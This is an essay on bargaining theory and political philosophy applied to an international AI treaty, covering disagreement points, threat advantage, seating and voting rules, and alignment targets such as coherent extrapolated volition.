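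(1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2).

The other party accepts this at once, because waiting to make its own offer would bring it no more. If the state has a discount factor of 0.97 and the coalition 0.93, the state gets 71.5% if it makes the first offer and 69.4% if the coalition does. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and the state's share approaches about 70%. This matches the asymmetric Nash solution with d = (0, 0) and a weight of about 0.7 for the state. A government might be more patient, and so have the higher discount factor, because it faces no election soon, while the coalition's members need a result before their mandates expire.

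This weight should not be chosen independently of the disagreement point, though. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two reasons for bargainers to settle, dislike of delay and fear that the talks will break down. Both lead to the Nash solution, but with different disagreement points. When delay is the main pressure, the disagreement point is the payoffs from a permanent impasse, and the more patient party has the larger weight. When the risk of breakdown is the main pressure, the disagreement point is the payoffs after a breakdown, and the weights become nearly equal.

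Binmore and colleagues add a third possibility, that a party leaves the talks for its outside option. This option has no effect unless it is worth more than the party would get by bargaining. Suppose the state and the coalition would otherwise split benefits of 100 equally. The state cannot gain by threatening to leave for 40, because the coalition knows the state would rather stay. If leaving were worth 60, the coalition would have to offer 60 and keep 40, so the state would get only what it could have had elsewhere. The alternative to bargaining might also be force. Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, added to Rubinstein's game an option to impose a settlement at some loss.

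The same two numbers, 40 and 10, can therefore produce different divisions, depending on what they represent. The next table gives the state's share. In the equal case, both parties have a discount rate of 5%. In the unequal case, the rate is 3% for the state and 7% for the coalition. In the last two rows, the parties receive nothing while they negotiate.

| What the 40 and 10 represent | Equal patience | State more patient |
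|---|---|---|
| What each receives while talks continue | 65 | 75 |
| What each receives if an outside event ends the talks | 50 to 65 | 65 to 70 |
| What each could get by walking away | 50 | 70 |

The second row gives ranges because the shares depend on how likely a breakdown is. In the right-hand column, for example, the state gets close to 70 when a breakdown is unlikely and close to 65 when it is very likely. It never gets 75, because patience and the breakdown payoffs cannot both have their full effect.

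The first row probably fits AI best, because a leading state would normally keep developing and selling AI systems while it negotiated. Its large payoff during the talks and its greater patience could then both count in full as separate advantages, and 75 would be a correct prediction. But a state may look patient only because it loses little from delay, and the figure of 40 already includes that advantage. Under the first row, a temporary pause in AI development during the talks would also change the final terms. If both sides received nothing while they negotiated, a state with no advantage in patience would get 50 instead of 65.

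These results are sensitive to the details of the model. Binmore and colleagues themselves found it worrying that Harsanyi and Selten had reached very different conclusions about outside options. It seems safe to say that a power-based weight needs its own justification, but much less safe to give that weight an exact value.

### One seat or several

The number of seats can matter as much as the weights. Suppose three equal parties must all agree on how to divide 90 units, and none gets anything otherwise. Nash's solution gives each party 30. If two of them merge and negotiate through a single seat, each seat gets 45. The pair's joint share falls from 60 to 45, or 22.5 for each member.

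In 1977 Harsanyi described the joint-bargaining paradox, in which two parties can weaken their bargaining position by merging into one. When every party must agree, each seat carries a veto, and the merged pair have given one up. The result seems odd because people usually expect to gain strength by combining. Under majority voting, two parties that combine their votes may gain voting power.

Suppose the coalition in the example of the state and the coalition consists of four countries that each have a seat, instead of sharing one, and that every seat must agree. The 50 units that remain after the disagreement payoffs are then split into five parts of 10. The state gets 40 + 10 = 50, and the four countries together get 10 + 40 = 50, compared with 35 when they shared a seat. If the state then obtained seats for five of its companies, which all bargained separately, the 50 units would be split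 into ten parts of 5. The state and its companies would together get 40 + 30 = 70, and the coalition would get 30.

Kalai's paper explains why seats and weights have the same effect. He proved that the asymmetric solutions are exactly those that arise when Nash's symmetric solution is applied to copies of the two original parties. Giving the state a weight of 0.7 is equivalent to having seven copies of it face three copies of the coalition. *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) notes that Kalai also saw that a player can often obtain more by adding fictitious players. A rule that gives every seat equal weight therefore needs another rule to decide who qualifies for a seat, or the parties will have reason to split up to gain seats.

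The paradox depends on what the merged parties can do. In *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, Imai gives an example in which three players divide a sum of money and two of them value additional money less as they get more. Bargaining separately, these two get a quarter each. If a single representative acts for both, they get only a third between them. But Imai argues that an ideal coalition could let its members keep acting individually under a binding contract to share the proceeds. In an earlier model with simpler preferences, such a coalition neither gained nor lost. The pair can even gain if their contract makes one member a tougher negotiator, and one such contract raises their joint share to two thirds.

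Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, likewise found that merging is unprofitable in pure bargaining, where nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees, but can be profitable in other cases. Negotiations over an AI agreement are often not pure bargaining, because some states could limit their own development, share research or withhold supplies without the rest.

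In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) worked out how to include groups that can act alone. In their solution, the parties still subtract each individual's disagreement payoff before sharing the gains, but a group's alternative matters only if the group could do better by leaving. In the earlier example, three equal parties share 90 units. If two of them could get 50 without the third, the division stays equal, because together they already get 60. If they could get 70, they must receive at least 70, so the division becomes 35, 35 and 20. When the weights are equal, Vohra and Ray describe the result as a "pragmatic ethic" that moves as close to equal payoffs as possible without driving any group away.

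Sometimes no division of the gains can keep every group in the agreement. In one of their examples, three countries pay for pollution control that benefits all of them equally. If the countries are identical and all cooperate, each gets about 3.46. A country that leaves while the other two continue to cooperate gets about 3.50, because it benefits from their efforts and does less itself. The total is too small to give all three countries 3.50, so full cooperation fails and two cooperate without the third. If those two share equally, each gets only about 2.89. Limits on AI could have the same structure if a state benefits from its neighbours' caution while it continues to take risks. Even equal seats would not solve this problem, though penalties for staying outside might.

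Predictions about many seats are also less reliable than those about two. Binmore and colleagues report an example by the economist Avner Shaked in which three players take turns proposing a division and all must accept it. If the players are reasonably patient, any division can be an equilibrium, meaning no player could gain by changing strategy alone. The equal split of 30 each is then only one possibility, and custom or procedural rules may decide which one the parties reach.

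### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

*Bargaining Solutions* (2026), a set of university lecture notes, presents Nash's formula alongside another popular answer to how players would agree on a fair division. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed that a different set of four axioms, without Nash's condition about removing unchosen options, also leads to a unique solution. Their solution gives the parties gains over the disagreement point in proportion to the most each could gain if the other gained nothing.

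With d = (40, 10) and 100 units to divide, each party could gain at most 50, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also gives the state 65 and the coalition 35. The two solutions differ when one party has less to gain. Suppose the coalition has too few data centres to use more than 40 units. Nash's solution still gives it 35, because the limit removes only agreements the parties would not have chosen. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the coalition's maximum gain falls to 30 while the state's stays at 50. They therefore split the 50 units above d in the ratio 5 to 3, which gives the state 71.25 in total and the coalition 28.75.

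This method would therefore penalise countries for having little capacity to benefit from AI, even if they never came close to that limit. It would also start from the same disagreement point, d, so a threat that moved d would still change the result.

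## Which disagreement point to use

Every solution in the last section starts from a disagreement point, and someone has to choose it. Governments that bargain face to face each form their own view of what would happen if the talks failed. An arbitrator, or the designer of a bargaining solver like davidad's, has to enter two numbers. These could describe the world as it is, a future that everyone fears or a situation that has never existed. For six candidates, Nash's solution with equal weights, which gives the state (100 + d1 − d2)/2, divides the 100 units as follows:

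| Baseline | Disagreement point | State's share | Coalition's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The status quo | (40, 10) | 65 | 35 |
| Both sides carry out their threats | (23, −3) | 63 | 37 |
| An unrestrained AI race with a 50% risk of catastrophe | (20, 5) | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| A state of nature without coercion | (30, 22) | 54 | 46 |
| Catastrophe for everyone | (0, 0) | 50 | 50 |
| An equal chance for each party of deciding alone | (50, 50) | 50 | 50 |

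The status quo favours whoever is ahead when it is measured. If the state rushes new data centres into service before then and raises its figure from 40 to 50, its share rises to 70. A party that expects this baseline has a reason to race before the talks begin. An early cut-off date would remove that incentive, but it would also preserve whatever lead existed on that date.

The threat baseline favors the side that can hurt the other with little harm to itself. In this example, it leaves the state 2 units worse off than the status quo does, because the coalition's threat to withhold chip-making equipment does more damage than the state's threat to cut off cloud services. The race baseline favors the likely winner, but this advantage shrinks as the race becomes more dangerous.

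For the fourth row, suppose 10 of the state's 40 units come from cyberattacks that leave the coalition 12 units worse off. Without the attacks, the state would have 30 and the coalition 22. The state would still lead by 8, and none of that lead comes from harming anyone.

The last two rows both produce an equal split, but each has a weakness. A baseline of universal catastrophe gives more to a party that minds catastrophe less. If the state's leaders valued it at 20 because their rival would perish too, the state's share would rise to 60. The baseline of deciding alone gives more to a party that would use its turn to do harm. In the table, each party would take all 100 units if it won the toss. If the state, on winning, would also push the coalition down to −40, the coalition's expected payoff would fall from 50 to 30 and the state would again get 60.

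### Threat advantage

Philosophers have argued about baselines since 1954, when Richard Braithwaite gave a lecture at Cambridge on game theory as a tool for moral philosophy. In the published version, Braithwaite (1955) arbitrates between two neighbours who disturb each other's music. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* gives their payoffs for an evening:

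| Who plays | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1/9 |

Braithwaite assumed that Luke and Matthew would both play if they failed to agree. This is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, who dislikes silence even more. Matthew therefore has a threat advantage. Failing to agree is less bad for him, so he can threaten it to get better terms.

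Braithwaite favoured a proportional solution, which keeps the two men's gains over the disagreement point in a fixed ratio. If their gains are equal on the scale in the table, Matthew plays on 16 evenings out of 23 and Luke on 7, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*. Nash's solution gives Luke only one evening in 14. Both results depend on using noise as the disagreement point. If the arbitrator used silence instead, equal gains would give Luke 12 evenings out of 23 and Matthew 11, even though the men's tastes would be the same.

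The philosopher John Rawls rejected this whole approach in *A Theory of Justice*, where he wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes a fuller statement from Rawls's later work, which says that the conditions for a fair agreement between free and equal people "must eliminate the bargaining advantages" that history gives to some members of any society. Rawls mentions political power and wealth as well as threats. A country's lead in chips looks like an advantage of this kind. By Rawls's standard, a fair baseline would leave out the state's remaining lead of 8 as well as its gains from cyberattacks.

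Rawls wrote about the members of one society, so applying his standard to states requires further argument. Many ordinary agreements also reflect threat advantage. A union may win higher wages because it can strike, and few people would call the contract unjust for that reason alone. An opponent of threat advantage therefore needs to explain which advantages a fair baseline should exclude.

David Gauthier offered an answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His bargainers care only about their own utility, but their starting positions may not include anything they gained by making others worse off. He called this condition the proviso and adapted it from John Locke's account of property. It rules out both Harsanyi's threat point and the baseline of the economist James Buchanan, who started from what people would have if they took whatever they could from each other.

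Gauthier's argument is partly about compliance. If someone seized the products of his work and then offered him a deal, he writes, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply" (quoted in *24. Morals by Agreement*, a 2009 blog post on the book). Lehning's *Right Constraints?* explains that the starting position matters so much to Gauthier because bargaining will pass any unfairness in it on to the outcome. In the 100-unit example, the cyberattacks are worth 11 units to the state, the difference between 65 and 54. Once the coalition has learned to stop the attacks, it has good reason to want those 11 units back.

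The proviso would still leave the state a good deal of leverage. Gauthier compares a person's situation with what it would be if the other party were absent. A state that refuses to sell chips leaves its customers no worse off than if it did not exist, so the proviso seems to allow the refusal. The same reasoning would let the coalition withhold chip-making equipment. It's unclear whether a state that races ahead counts as bettering itself at its neighbours' expense, since it may endanger them without gaining anything from the danger itself.

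Koons (1994) criticises the baseline set by Gauthier's proviso on different grounds. He treats defining fairness as essentially a coordination problem. If he is right, several baselines could support a stable agreement, as long as each side expected the other to use the same one. Self-interest alone would then not single out the no-coercion baseline.

Barry's *Theories of Justice* begins with Braithwaite's neighbours and distinguishes justice as mutual advantage from justice as impartiality. The first needs a disagreement point because fair terms must leave everyone better off than they would be without an agreement, which gives each party a selfish reason to accept them. The second doesn't need one, because fair terms are those that one could defend to everyone, whatever their bargaining position.

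The two ideas differ most over a country that has no chips and nothing to withhold. Its participation adds nothing to the 100 units, so mutual advantage gives the others no reason to offer it a share. Gauthier's proviso would forbid them to rob it, but would not entitle it to any of the benefits. Impartiality would require them to count its people's interests in full.

A realist can reply that a baseline nobody would face cannot hold the strong to the bargain. If the talks fail, the state will have its 40 units, not what it would have in an imaginary world without cyberattacks, and it knows this while it negotiates. This reply has force against both Gauthier and Rawls, but much less against a baseline that accounts for shared danger, because the state would face that danger if the talks failed.

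### Shared risk

Suppose that failure to agree leads to a catastrophe with probability P, that catastrophe is worth 0 to both sides, and that an agreement would prevent it. If the parties avoid catastrophe, they get 40 and 10 as before. The disagreement point becomes

d = (40(1 − P), 10(1 − P)),

and the state's share is 50 + 15(1 − P).

| Risk of catastrophe, P | Disagreement point | State's share | Coalition's share |
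|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (40, 10) | 65 | 35 |
| 10% | (36, 9) | 63.5 | 36.5 |
| 50% | (20, 5) | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| 90% | (4, 1) | 51.5 | 48.5 |

The state's share falls because it has more to lose. A 50% risk reduces its disagreement payoff by 20 units and the coalition's by only 5, so the coalition gains 7.5 units without becoming any stronger. The effect is small at moderate risk. At 10%, the figure in Aarne and Petrie's example of a race, the state's share falls by only 1.5 units.

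These figures assume the parties agree on P. If the state puts the risk at 10% and the coalition puts it at 50%, and each knows what the other believes, their disagreement payoffs are 36 and 5. The state then gets 65.5, slightly more than if there were no risk at all. If their beliefs are reversed, the payoffs are 20 and 9 and the state gets 55.5. Each side does better when it is the less worried one, so each has a reason to appear calmer than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar Cold War finding by Thomas Schelling, that irrationality can sometimes be an advantage in a conflict.

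*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) gives an example with the same difficulty. Two parties who would otherwise fight over some territory could hold a lottery for it, with each party's odds matching its odds of winning a war. Both would avoid the losses from fighting, but they would need to know those odds, and the weaker party might insist on even ones. A joint scientific assessment of AI risk could help states agree on P, but a leading state might resist the assessment if it expected to lose several units because of the findings.

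The calculation also assumes that both sides lose everything in a catastrophe, but the result is the same whenever catastrophe has equal value for both. If it were worth −50 to each, a 50% risk would give a disagreement point of (−5, −20) and the state would still get 57.5. The result changes if the values differ. If the state kept 20 units after a catastrophe and the coalition kept nothing, the same risk would give (30, 5) and the state would get 62.5. Human extinction fits the assumption of equal values, but a collapse of computer networks might not, since a rich state could probably recover sooner.

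A shared-risk baseline is also open to manipulation. The coalition's share grows with P, so the coalition could gain by letting its own developers take more risks, provided the state believed that an agreement would stop them. This would be another threat, and it would endanger people outside the negotiations.

### Baselines for an AI that serves everyone

AI alignment researchers face a version of this problem when they ask how one very powerful AI system should serve billions of people who want different things. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, suggested using everyone's death as the disagreement point, so that nobody would receive an outcome they considered worse than death. She thinks this is a natural choice if the alternative to a well-designed AI is one that kills everybody.

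This is a low minimum for someone millions of people hate, because Nash's solution might still let them do unpleasant things to that person. Kosoy therefore proposed bargaining in two stages. The first stage removes each person's wishes about other people's experiences by treating those experiences as if they were already exactly what the person wanted. People would then bargain mainly over their own lives.

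The second stage takes the result of the first as its disagreement point, restores people's real preferences, and lets them trade. If Alice's life includes something that horrifies Bob but matters little to her, and Bob's life includes something that horrifies Alice but matters little to him, both can give those things up. This order prevents a wish to see someone suffer from lowering that person's position before trading starts. For states, editing preferences in a similar way would remove the advantage of leaders who valued catastrophe at 20 only because their rival would perish too.

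The procedure depends on people reporting their preferences honestly. A person could claim that an acceptable outcome was worse than death in order to rule it out. Kosoy suggested giving everyone an AI "lawyer" to argue for them, but a critic replied that the lawyers would have the same incentive to lie, so some chance of everyone dying would remain. Kosoy agreed that the solution wasn't very satisfactory. Governments have the same incentive to claim that acceptable outcomes are unacceptable.

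A different baseline gives everyone an equal chance of deciding alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in a model for weighing conflicting moral theories, in which delegates for each theory negotiate as if chance would settle the vote. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, adopted the model for coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that an AI do what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. A majority certain to win could ignore everyone else, so the model uses chance to make it compromise with minorities that might be chosen to decide.

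Thomas Cederborg objects, in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, that this baseline gives extra power to people who want to hurt others. The more harm they would do if chosen, the more the rest will concede to prevent it. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added in 2023 to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. His example has 1% of people who would create a hell for everyone else, and a hell that is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 to an ordinary person, the baseline is worth at most

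0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 99% would therefore do better to give the minority all the resources in return for a promise not to hurt anyone. If hell were only 50 times as bad, the baseline would be worth 0.49, and the minority could still demand about half of what the others hoped for. The minority must really want to do the harm, because someone who was only pretending would have no reason to carry it out if chosen.

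Cederborg also considers two repairs. One allows delegates to vote only for actions that make nobody worse off. He argues that with billions of people, every action, including doing nothing, would make someone worse off, so no options would remain. The other repair removes chance, but then a united majority of 51% could do whatever it liked to the other 49%. His first criticism is weaker for a treaty among a few governments, because each can judge the package as a whole, though some of their citizens could still lose from it.

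### Threat-resistant solutions

Another approach changes the bargaining rule so that parties gain less from threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, argues that several standard solutions reward threats because they rest on an imagined contest in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. Under these solutions, a new weapon can raise its owner's share even if nobody uses it.

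Diffractor's replacement is the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. The two sides imagine that one of them moves first. The first mover takes as much as it can, but must leave the other side what that side could get by looking after its own interests. The final division is the average of the results from both orders. In the 100-unit example, the state would get 90 if it moved first and 40 if the coalition did. The average is 65, the same as under Nash's solution.

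The difference appears when one side gains the power to do damage. Suppose the state gets a button that destroys 10 units of the coalition's payoff, whether or not the two sides reach an agreement. Pressing it would reduce the amount the state must leave for the coalition from 10 to 0, but it would also reduce the total from 100 to 90. The state could still take only 90, so it would gain nothing from the button. Diffractor proved that adding buttons of this kind never changes the ROSE value.

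However, most diplomatic threats are conditional, and the ROSE value protects less against those. If the state would cut off cloud services only after a refusal, the total stays at 100 but the coalition's alternative falls to 0. In the simplest application of the rule, the state then takes 100 when it moves first and gets 70 on average. The same threat gives the state only 67.5 in Nash's theory. The coalition does worse under the ROSE value because that value leaves out the 5 units the state would lose by carrying out the threat.

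The ROSE value does limit what extreme threats can achieve. If the state could do 100 units of damage with the same loss to itself, Nash's theory would give it 112.5, and the coalition would be paying 12.5 to avoid the damage. The ROSE value would stay at 70, as long as the state could get no more than 100 from an agreement without extra payments. Diffractor therefore describes the ROSE value as threat-resistant rather than threat-proof.

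Macé and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, each side can secure at least what it would get from its least preferred efficient agreement, without the parties having to choose a single solution. Suppose the possible agreements range from 60 for the state and 40 for the coalition to 70 and 30. If the two sides made incompatible demands, the state would still get at least 60 and the coalition at least 30, rather than the 23 and −3 they would get from carrying out their threats. This requires each side to be able to verify the other's commitments with certainty. AI systems might do this by reading each other's code, but governments cannot read each other's intentions that way. Macé and colleagues also note that such transparency could make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

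States could get some of this protection by ruling out extreme agreements before they bargain. Suppose they first accept that any agreement must give the coalition at least 20. The state could then take at most 80 when moving first, and the ROSE value would give it 60. A threat that cut the coalition's no-agreement payoff from 10 to 0 would no longer change the result, because every permitted agreement already gives the coalition at least 20. The state would give up 5 units by accepting this minimum, so the coalition might have to offer something in return.

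### Baselines and outside options

The designer of a bargaining solver can enter any disagreement point, but that choice does not change what the state could get by leaving. If leaving is worth 40, every division in the first table gives the state enough reason to stay. Before anyone runs the solver, the state would argue for the baseline that gives it 65 rather than 54. But once the parties had agreed without coercion on the baseline that gives it 54, it would lose 14 units by leaving. The realist reply is therefore stronger as a prediction about which baseline powerful states will support than as an objection to the fairer baselines.

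The reply succeeds when the outside option is worth more than the offer, for example if the state could get 60 by leaving. The designers could raise its share from 54 to 60. Or they could enter 60 as the state's disagreement payoff and leave the coalition's at 10, in which case Nash's solution would give the state 75. Both methods keep the state in the agreement, but the second moves another 15 units from the coalition to the state. The realist argument about compliance supports the first method, because it establishes only a minimum that the state must receive. Giving the state the other 15 units would require a different argument.

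A treaty can sometimes make its written baseline what actually happens when the parties disagree, for example if AI chips revert to an agreed set of rules whenever the parties cannot agree on new ones. Otherwise, whether the state stays depends on what it believes would happen if it left. Designers who put the risk of catastrophe at 90% would offer it 51.5, but its leaders would leave if they thought there was no such risk and expected to get 60 on their own.

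## What moral equality asks of a seating rule

A fairer baseline limits what a strong state can gain from its leverage, but it does not settle who the parties should be. In the 100-unit example, the coalition counts as one party whether it represents ten million people or four billion. Moral equality, the principle that every person's interests and claims count equally, makes that number matter. People who appeal to it may want any of three things:

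- Equal consideration of interests: whoever makes the rules gives the same interest the same weight, no matter whose it is.
- Equal say: every person has the same influence over the rules.
- Equal standing of states: every state has a seat and one vote.

Equal consideration does not require an equal say, because a council can have a duty to protect people who have no seat. It has less reason to protect them, though, than a council that answers to them. Wiens (2016), in *Cosmopolitanism and Competition*, notes that global egalitarians and their "statist" rivals, who resist extending egalitarian principles beyond the state, both hold that all persons are morally equal. They disagree about which institutions this equality requires.

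### One vote per state or one per person

States differ so much in population that giving them equal standing rules out giving people an equal say. The United Nations estimates that India has about 1.46 billion people and Tuvalu about 9,500. If each country has one vote, a citizen of Tuvalu has roughly 150,000 times the voting weight of a citizen of India.

Votes in proportion to population would remove this gap, but they would also let a handful of governments decide everything. The next table shows how few states could pass a decision by simple majority under each rule, if all 193 members of the United Nations took part:

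| Rule | Fewest states needed | Their share of the world's people |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | 97 | Less than 4%, if they are the smallest |
| Votes by population | 7 | Just over half |
| Votes by compute | 1 (the United States) | About 4% |

Wiens proposes judging institutions by how widely they spread political competition. Votes weighted by compute do worst by that standard, because the same state would win every time. The treaty could also require both a majority of states and a majority of population. No small group could then impose a decision, but the 97 least populous states could block one, as could the seven most populous (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil). That is a serious drawback if a limit on AI training needs tightening quickly.

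Weighting votes by population would still give the votes to governments. China's government would cast 17% of them on behalf of 1.4 billion people who have never chosen it in a competitive national election. Elected governments can be unrepresentative too. Suppose states with 51% of the world's people favour a looser training limit, and 51% of the people in each state agree with their government. The looser limit would pass with the support of 26% of humanity, even if everyone else opposed it.

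### Rawls's case for peoples

The best-known philosophical case for seating whole societies comes from Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, he asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in it. In *The Law of Peoples*, he repeated the exercise for relations between societies, with each party representing a people instead of a person.

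His reason is toleration. He thinks liberal societies should accept some non-liberal ones as equals, provided they are peaceful, honour basic human rights and have a legal system that their own people consider legitimate. Some of these societies do not regard their members as free and equal citizens, so giving every person on Earth the same say would impose a liberal idea on them. Freeman (2006), in *The law of peoples, social cooperation, human rights, and distributive justice*, defends this view by arguing that political justice arises from social cooperation.

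Rawls's argument gives the realist little support. Behind the veil, the parties do not know how strong their own people are, so none could favour votes by compute in the expectation of gaining from them. The argument also does not fully support one vote for every state. In *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge points out that Rawls gives representatives only to "well-ordered" peoples. This excludes aggressive "outlaw states", "burdened societies" that lack the means to be well-ordered, and "benevolent absolutisms". An AI treaty with this entry test might exclude a government whose data centres most need inspection.

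In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, Pogge (1994) also doubts that the idea of "a people" is clear enough to be given so much importance. Official borders often don't match a shared language, culture or history, and a group can be a people to a greater or lesser degree. He would rather disperse the powers of sovereignty over several levels of government, as he proposed in *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty* (1992).

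Rawls had compared national borders to those of the American states, which are historical accidents that may still serve a purpose. Pogge answers that being born in Kansas rather than Iowa hardly matters, but being born Mexican rather than American matters a great deal. His answer suggests that unequal national votes do limited harm if the text of an AI agreement guarantees everyone the same protection from dangerous systems and similar access to safe ones. If the council instead decides these things case by case, a citizen of India has a strong complaint about Tuvalu's vote.

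Beitz (2000) writes in *Rawls's Law of peoples* that Rawls hoped to show that his more conservative premises would lead to much the same policies as cosmopolitan theories, which start from individuals. That may be true of human rights or aid, but it is clearly false of voting rules, where counting persons equally instead of peoples raises India's share of the votes from 0.5% to 18%.

### The egalitarian argument

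The egalitarian case against seating by leverage runs as follows:

1. Powerful AI affects everyone.
2. Everyone it affects has an equal claim to a say in how it is governed.
3. Leverage is morally arbitrary, so having more of it does not strengthen anyone's claim.
4. Leverage should therefore not set the weights.

Pogge criticises the present world order because members of some peoples have a much better chance than members of others of influencing the international decisions that affect them. He considers this a fault in a world as interdependent as ours, but his article defends only the weaker claim that a theory of global justice must be sensitive to international inequality.

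In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that theorists should look for fair principles to build into AI systems, which people could endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than for the true moral principles. In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling treat alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They reject two common goals for an AI system, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless. Neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties, and they think both rest on the wrong kind of justification. A person harmed by a system could reasonably want to know more than whether it obeyed its user.

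Gabriel and his colleague Laura Weidinger told Nautilus, a science magazine, that everyone affected by AI should have a say in the principles that govern it. This is close to the egalitarian argument, but people can have a say without having an equal say, so the egalitarian argument needs a further reason for equality.

The premise that AI affects everyone is strongest for catastrophe. If an AI system could cause human extinction, a farmer in Malawi has as much to lose as an engineer in California. The premise is weaker for many of the decisions a treaty council would make, such as how often inspectors may enter a particular data centre. An egalitarian could accept giving the host country a larger say over how often those inspections happen, as long as it has no larger say over limits on AI training.

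Claims can also differ in strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, an abstract for a talk, starts from Gabriel's approach and adds the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose a developer wants to run a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing each of the 10 million people in the host country, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing each person elsewhere. Each resident's claim is 100 times as strong as that of a person elsewhere. Weighting everyone by risk would give the host country about 11% of the votes, although it has 0.12% of the world's people.

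A realist might argue from the same theory that the leading state may have a stronger claim because it gives up the most profit when it accepts a limit. But forgone profit counts as a loss only if the state was entitled to run the risk in the first place, and that depends on the choice of baseline. The people who face the risk can show that they have something to lose without relying on a favourable baseline.

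Leverage seems largely arbitrary. Pogge compares being born on one side of a border to being born with a certain sex or skin colour, or to rich parents, and few people in the United States did anything to bring about its share of the world's compute. The engineers and investors who took risks to build the chips and data centres may deserve the income, but it does not follow that they deserve to decide what risks others must bear. A company that builds a factory earns the right to sell its goods, but not to set the pollution limits for the town downstream.

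The realist has a better objection: the leading states know more about AI and will have to carry out most of the rules. Knowledge and responsibility are not arbitrary, and they are good reasons to give these states places on technical committees and to hear them before changing a limit. They are weaker reasons for allocating votes by compute, because compute is a poor measure of knowledge. For example, Oracle owns far more chips than many of the laboratories that study AI risk.

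### When equal consideration permits unequal votes

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if votes should directly reflect people's claims. A defender of unequal votes can accept that leverage gives no one a claim to more votes and still argue that giving more votes to the strong would protect everyone else better.

Suppose that, without a catastrophe, a person in one of the poorest countries would have a future worth 10 under a treaty with equal votes, and 9 under a treaty that gives the leading state a veto. A catastrophe is worth 0. If equal votes would drive the leader away and leave a 20% risk of catastrophe, while the veto would keep it in and cut the risk to 5%, the two treaties are worth

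0.8 × 10 = 8 and 0.95 × 9 = 8.55.

The poorest would do better under the veto. But if the leader would stay under either rule, the risk would be 5% in both cases, equal votes would be worth 9.5 to them, and the veto would only make them worse off. Someone who gives every person equal consideration could therefore support either rule, depending on what the leader would do.

This reasoning resembles Rawls's difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only when they most benefit the worst-off. Gabriel similarly asks for particular attention to how AI affects the worst-off members of society in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. But Rawls applied a stricter test to votes and other political rights in *A Theory of Justice* instead of the difference principle. Under that test, people with fewer rights must be able to accept the inequality because it better protects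 their other liberties. He compared such an arrangement to passengers who let the captain steer because they trust the captain to bring everyone safely to port.

The comparison with a captain does not fit an AI treaty well. Passengers and captain want to reach the same port, but a leading developer may want to take more risk than the others because it keeps most of the gains. Weaker states would have good reason to accept the leader's veto if the leader would not join without it, and much less reason to accept it as a sign of the leader's better judgment. They could also insist that the treaty be no more unequal than is necessary to keep the leader in.

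An agreement could also give people a share of the benefits without giving them votes. Pogge proposed a tax on the oil, minerals and other resources that each country uses, with the revenue going to the world's poor. He compares humanity's stake to preferred stock, which pays an income but carries no control. Governments could tax AI compute in the same way. People without votes would then share in the gains from the technology, but the tax would not protect them from an unsafe system, so it answers only part of the egalitarian's complaint.

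### Coherent extrapolated volition

Equality may also have a strategic advantage, because rivals might agree on it before they start to fight. Yudkowsky used this argument for coherent extrapolated volition, which gives every living person equal weight in deciding what a very powerful AI should do. As Arbital describes it, the AI would act only where most people's wishes would agree if they knew more, thought longer and had more self-control. For example, it might protect everyone from a hostile AI but leave personal choices, such as pizza toppings, to each person.

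Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives a moral and a strategic reason for including everyone. The programmers are ordinary people who have not earned a larger vote than anybody else. If the design favoured some people, the rest would have a motive to fight over it.

Yudkowsky tests advice about an AI's design by removing the adviser's name from it. Someone called Dennis may think it fair for Dennis to own the world, but no one else has any reason to recommend this. Yudkowsky then imagines cautious al-Qaeda programmers asking what they would advise an atheist who was building the same AI. The atheist would never agree to include only Muslims, so the most they could ask of him is to include everyone. To be consistent, the programmers should follow that advice themselves.

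However, deleting names does not exclude every self-serving rule. The United States could recommend allocating votes by compute without mentioning itself. To prevent this, advisers would also have to ignore how much compute they have. That reintroduces Rawls's veil of ignorance, which is a lot to ask of a government during a negotiation.

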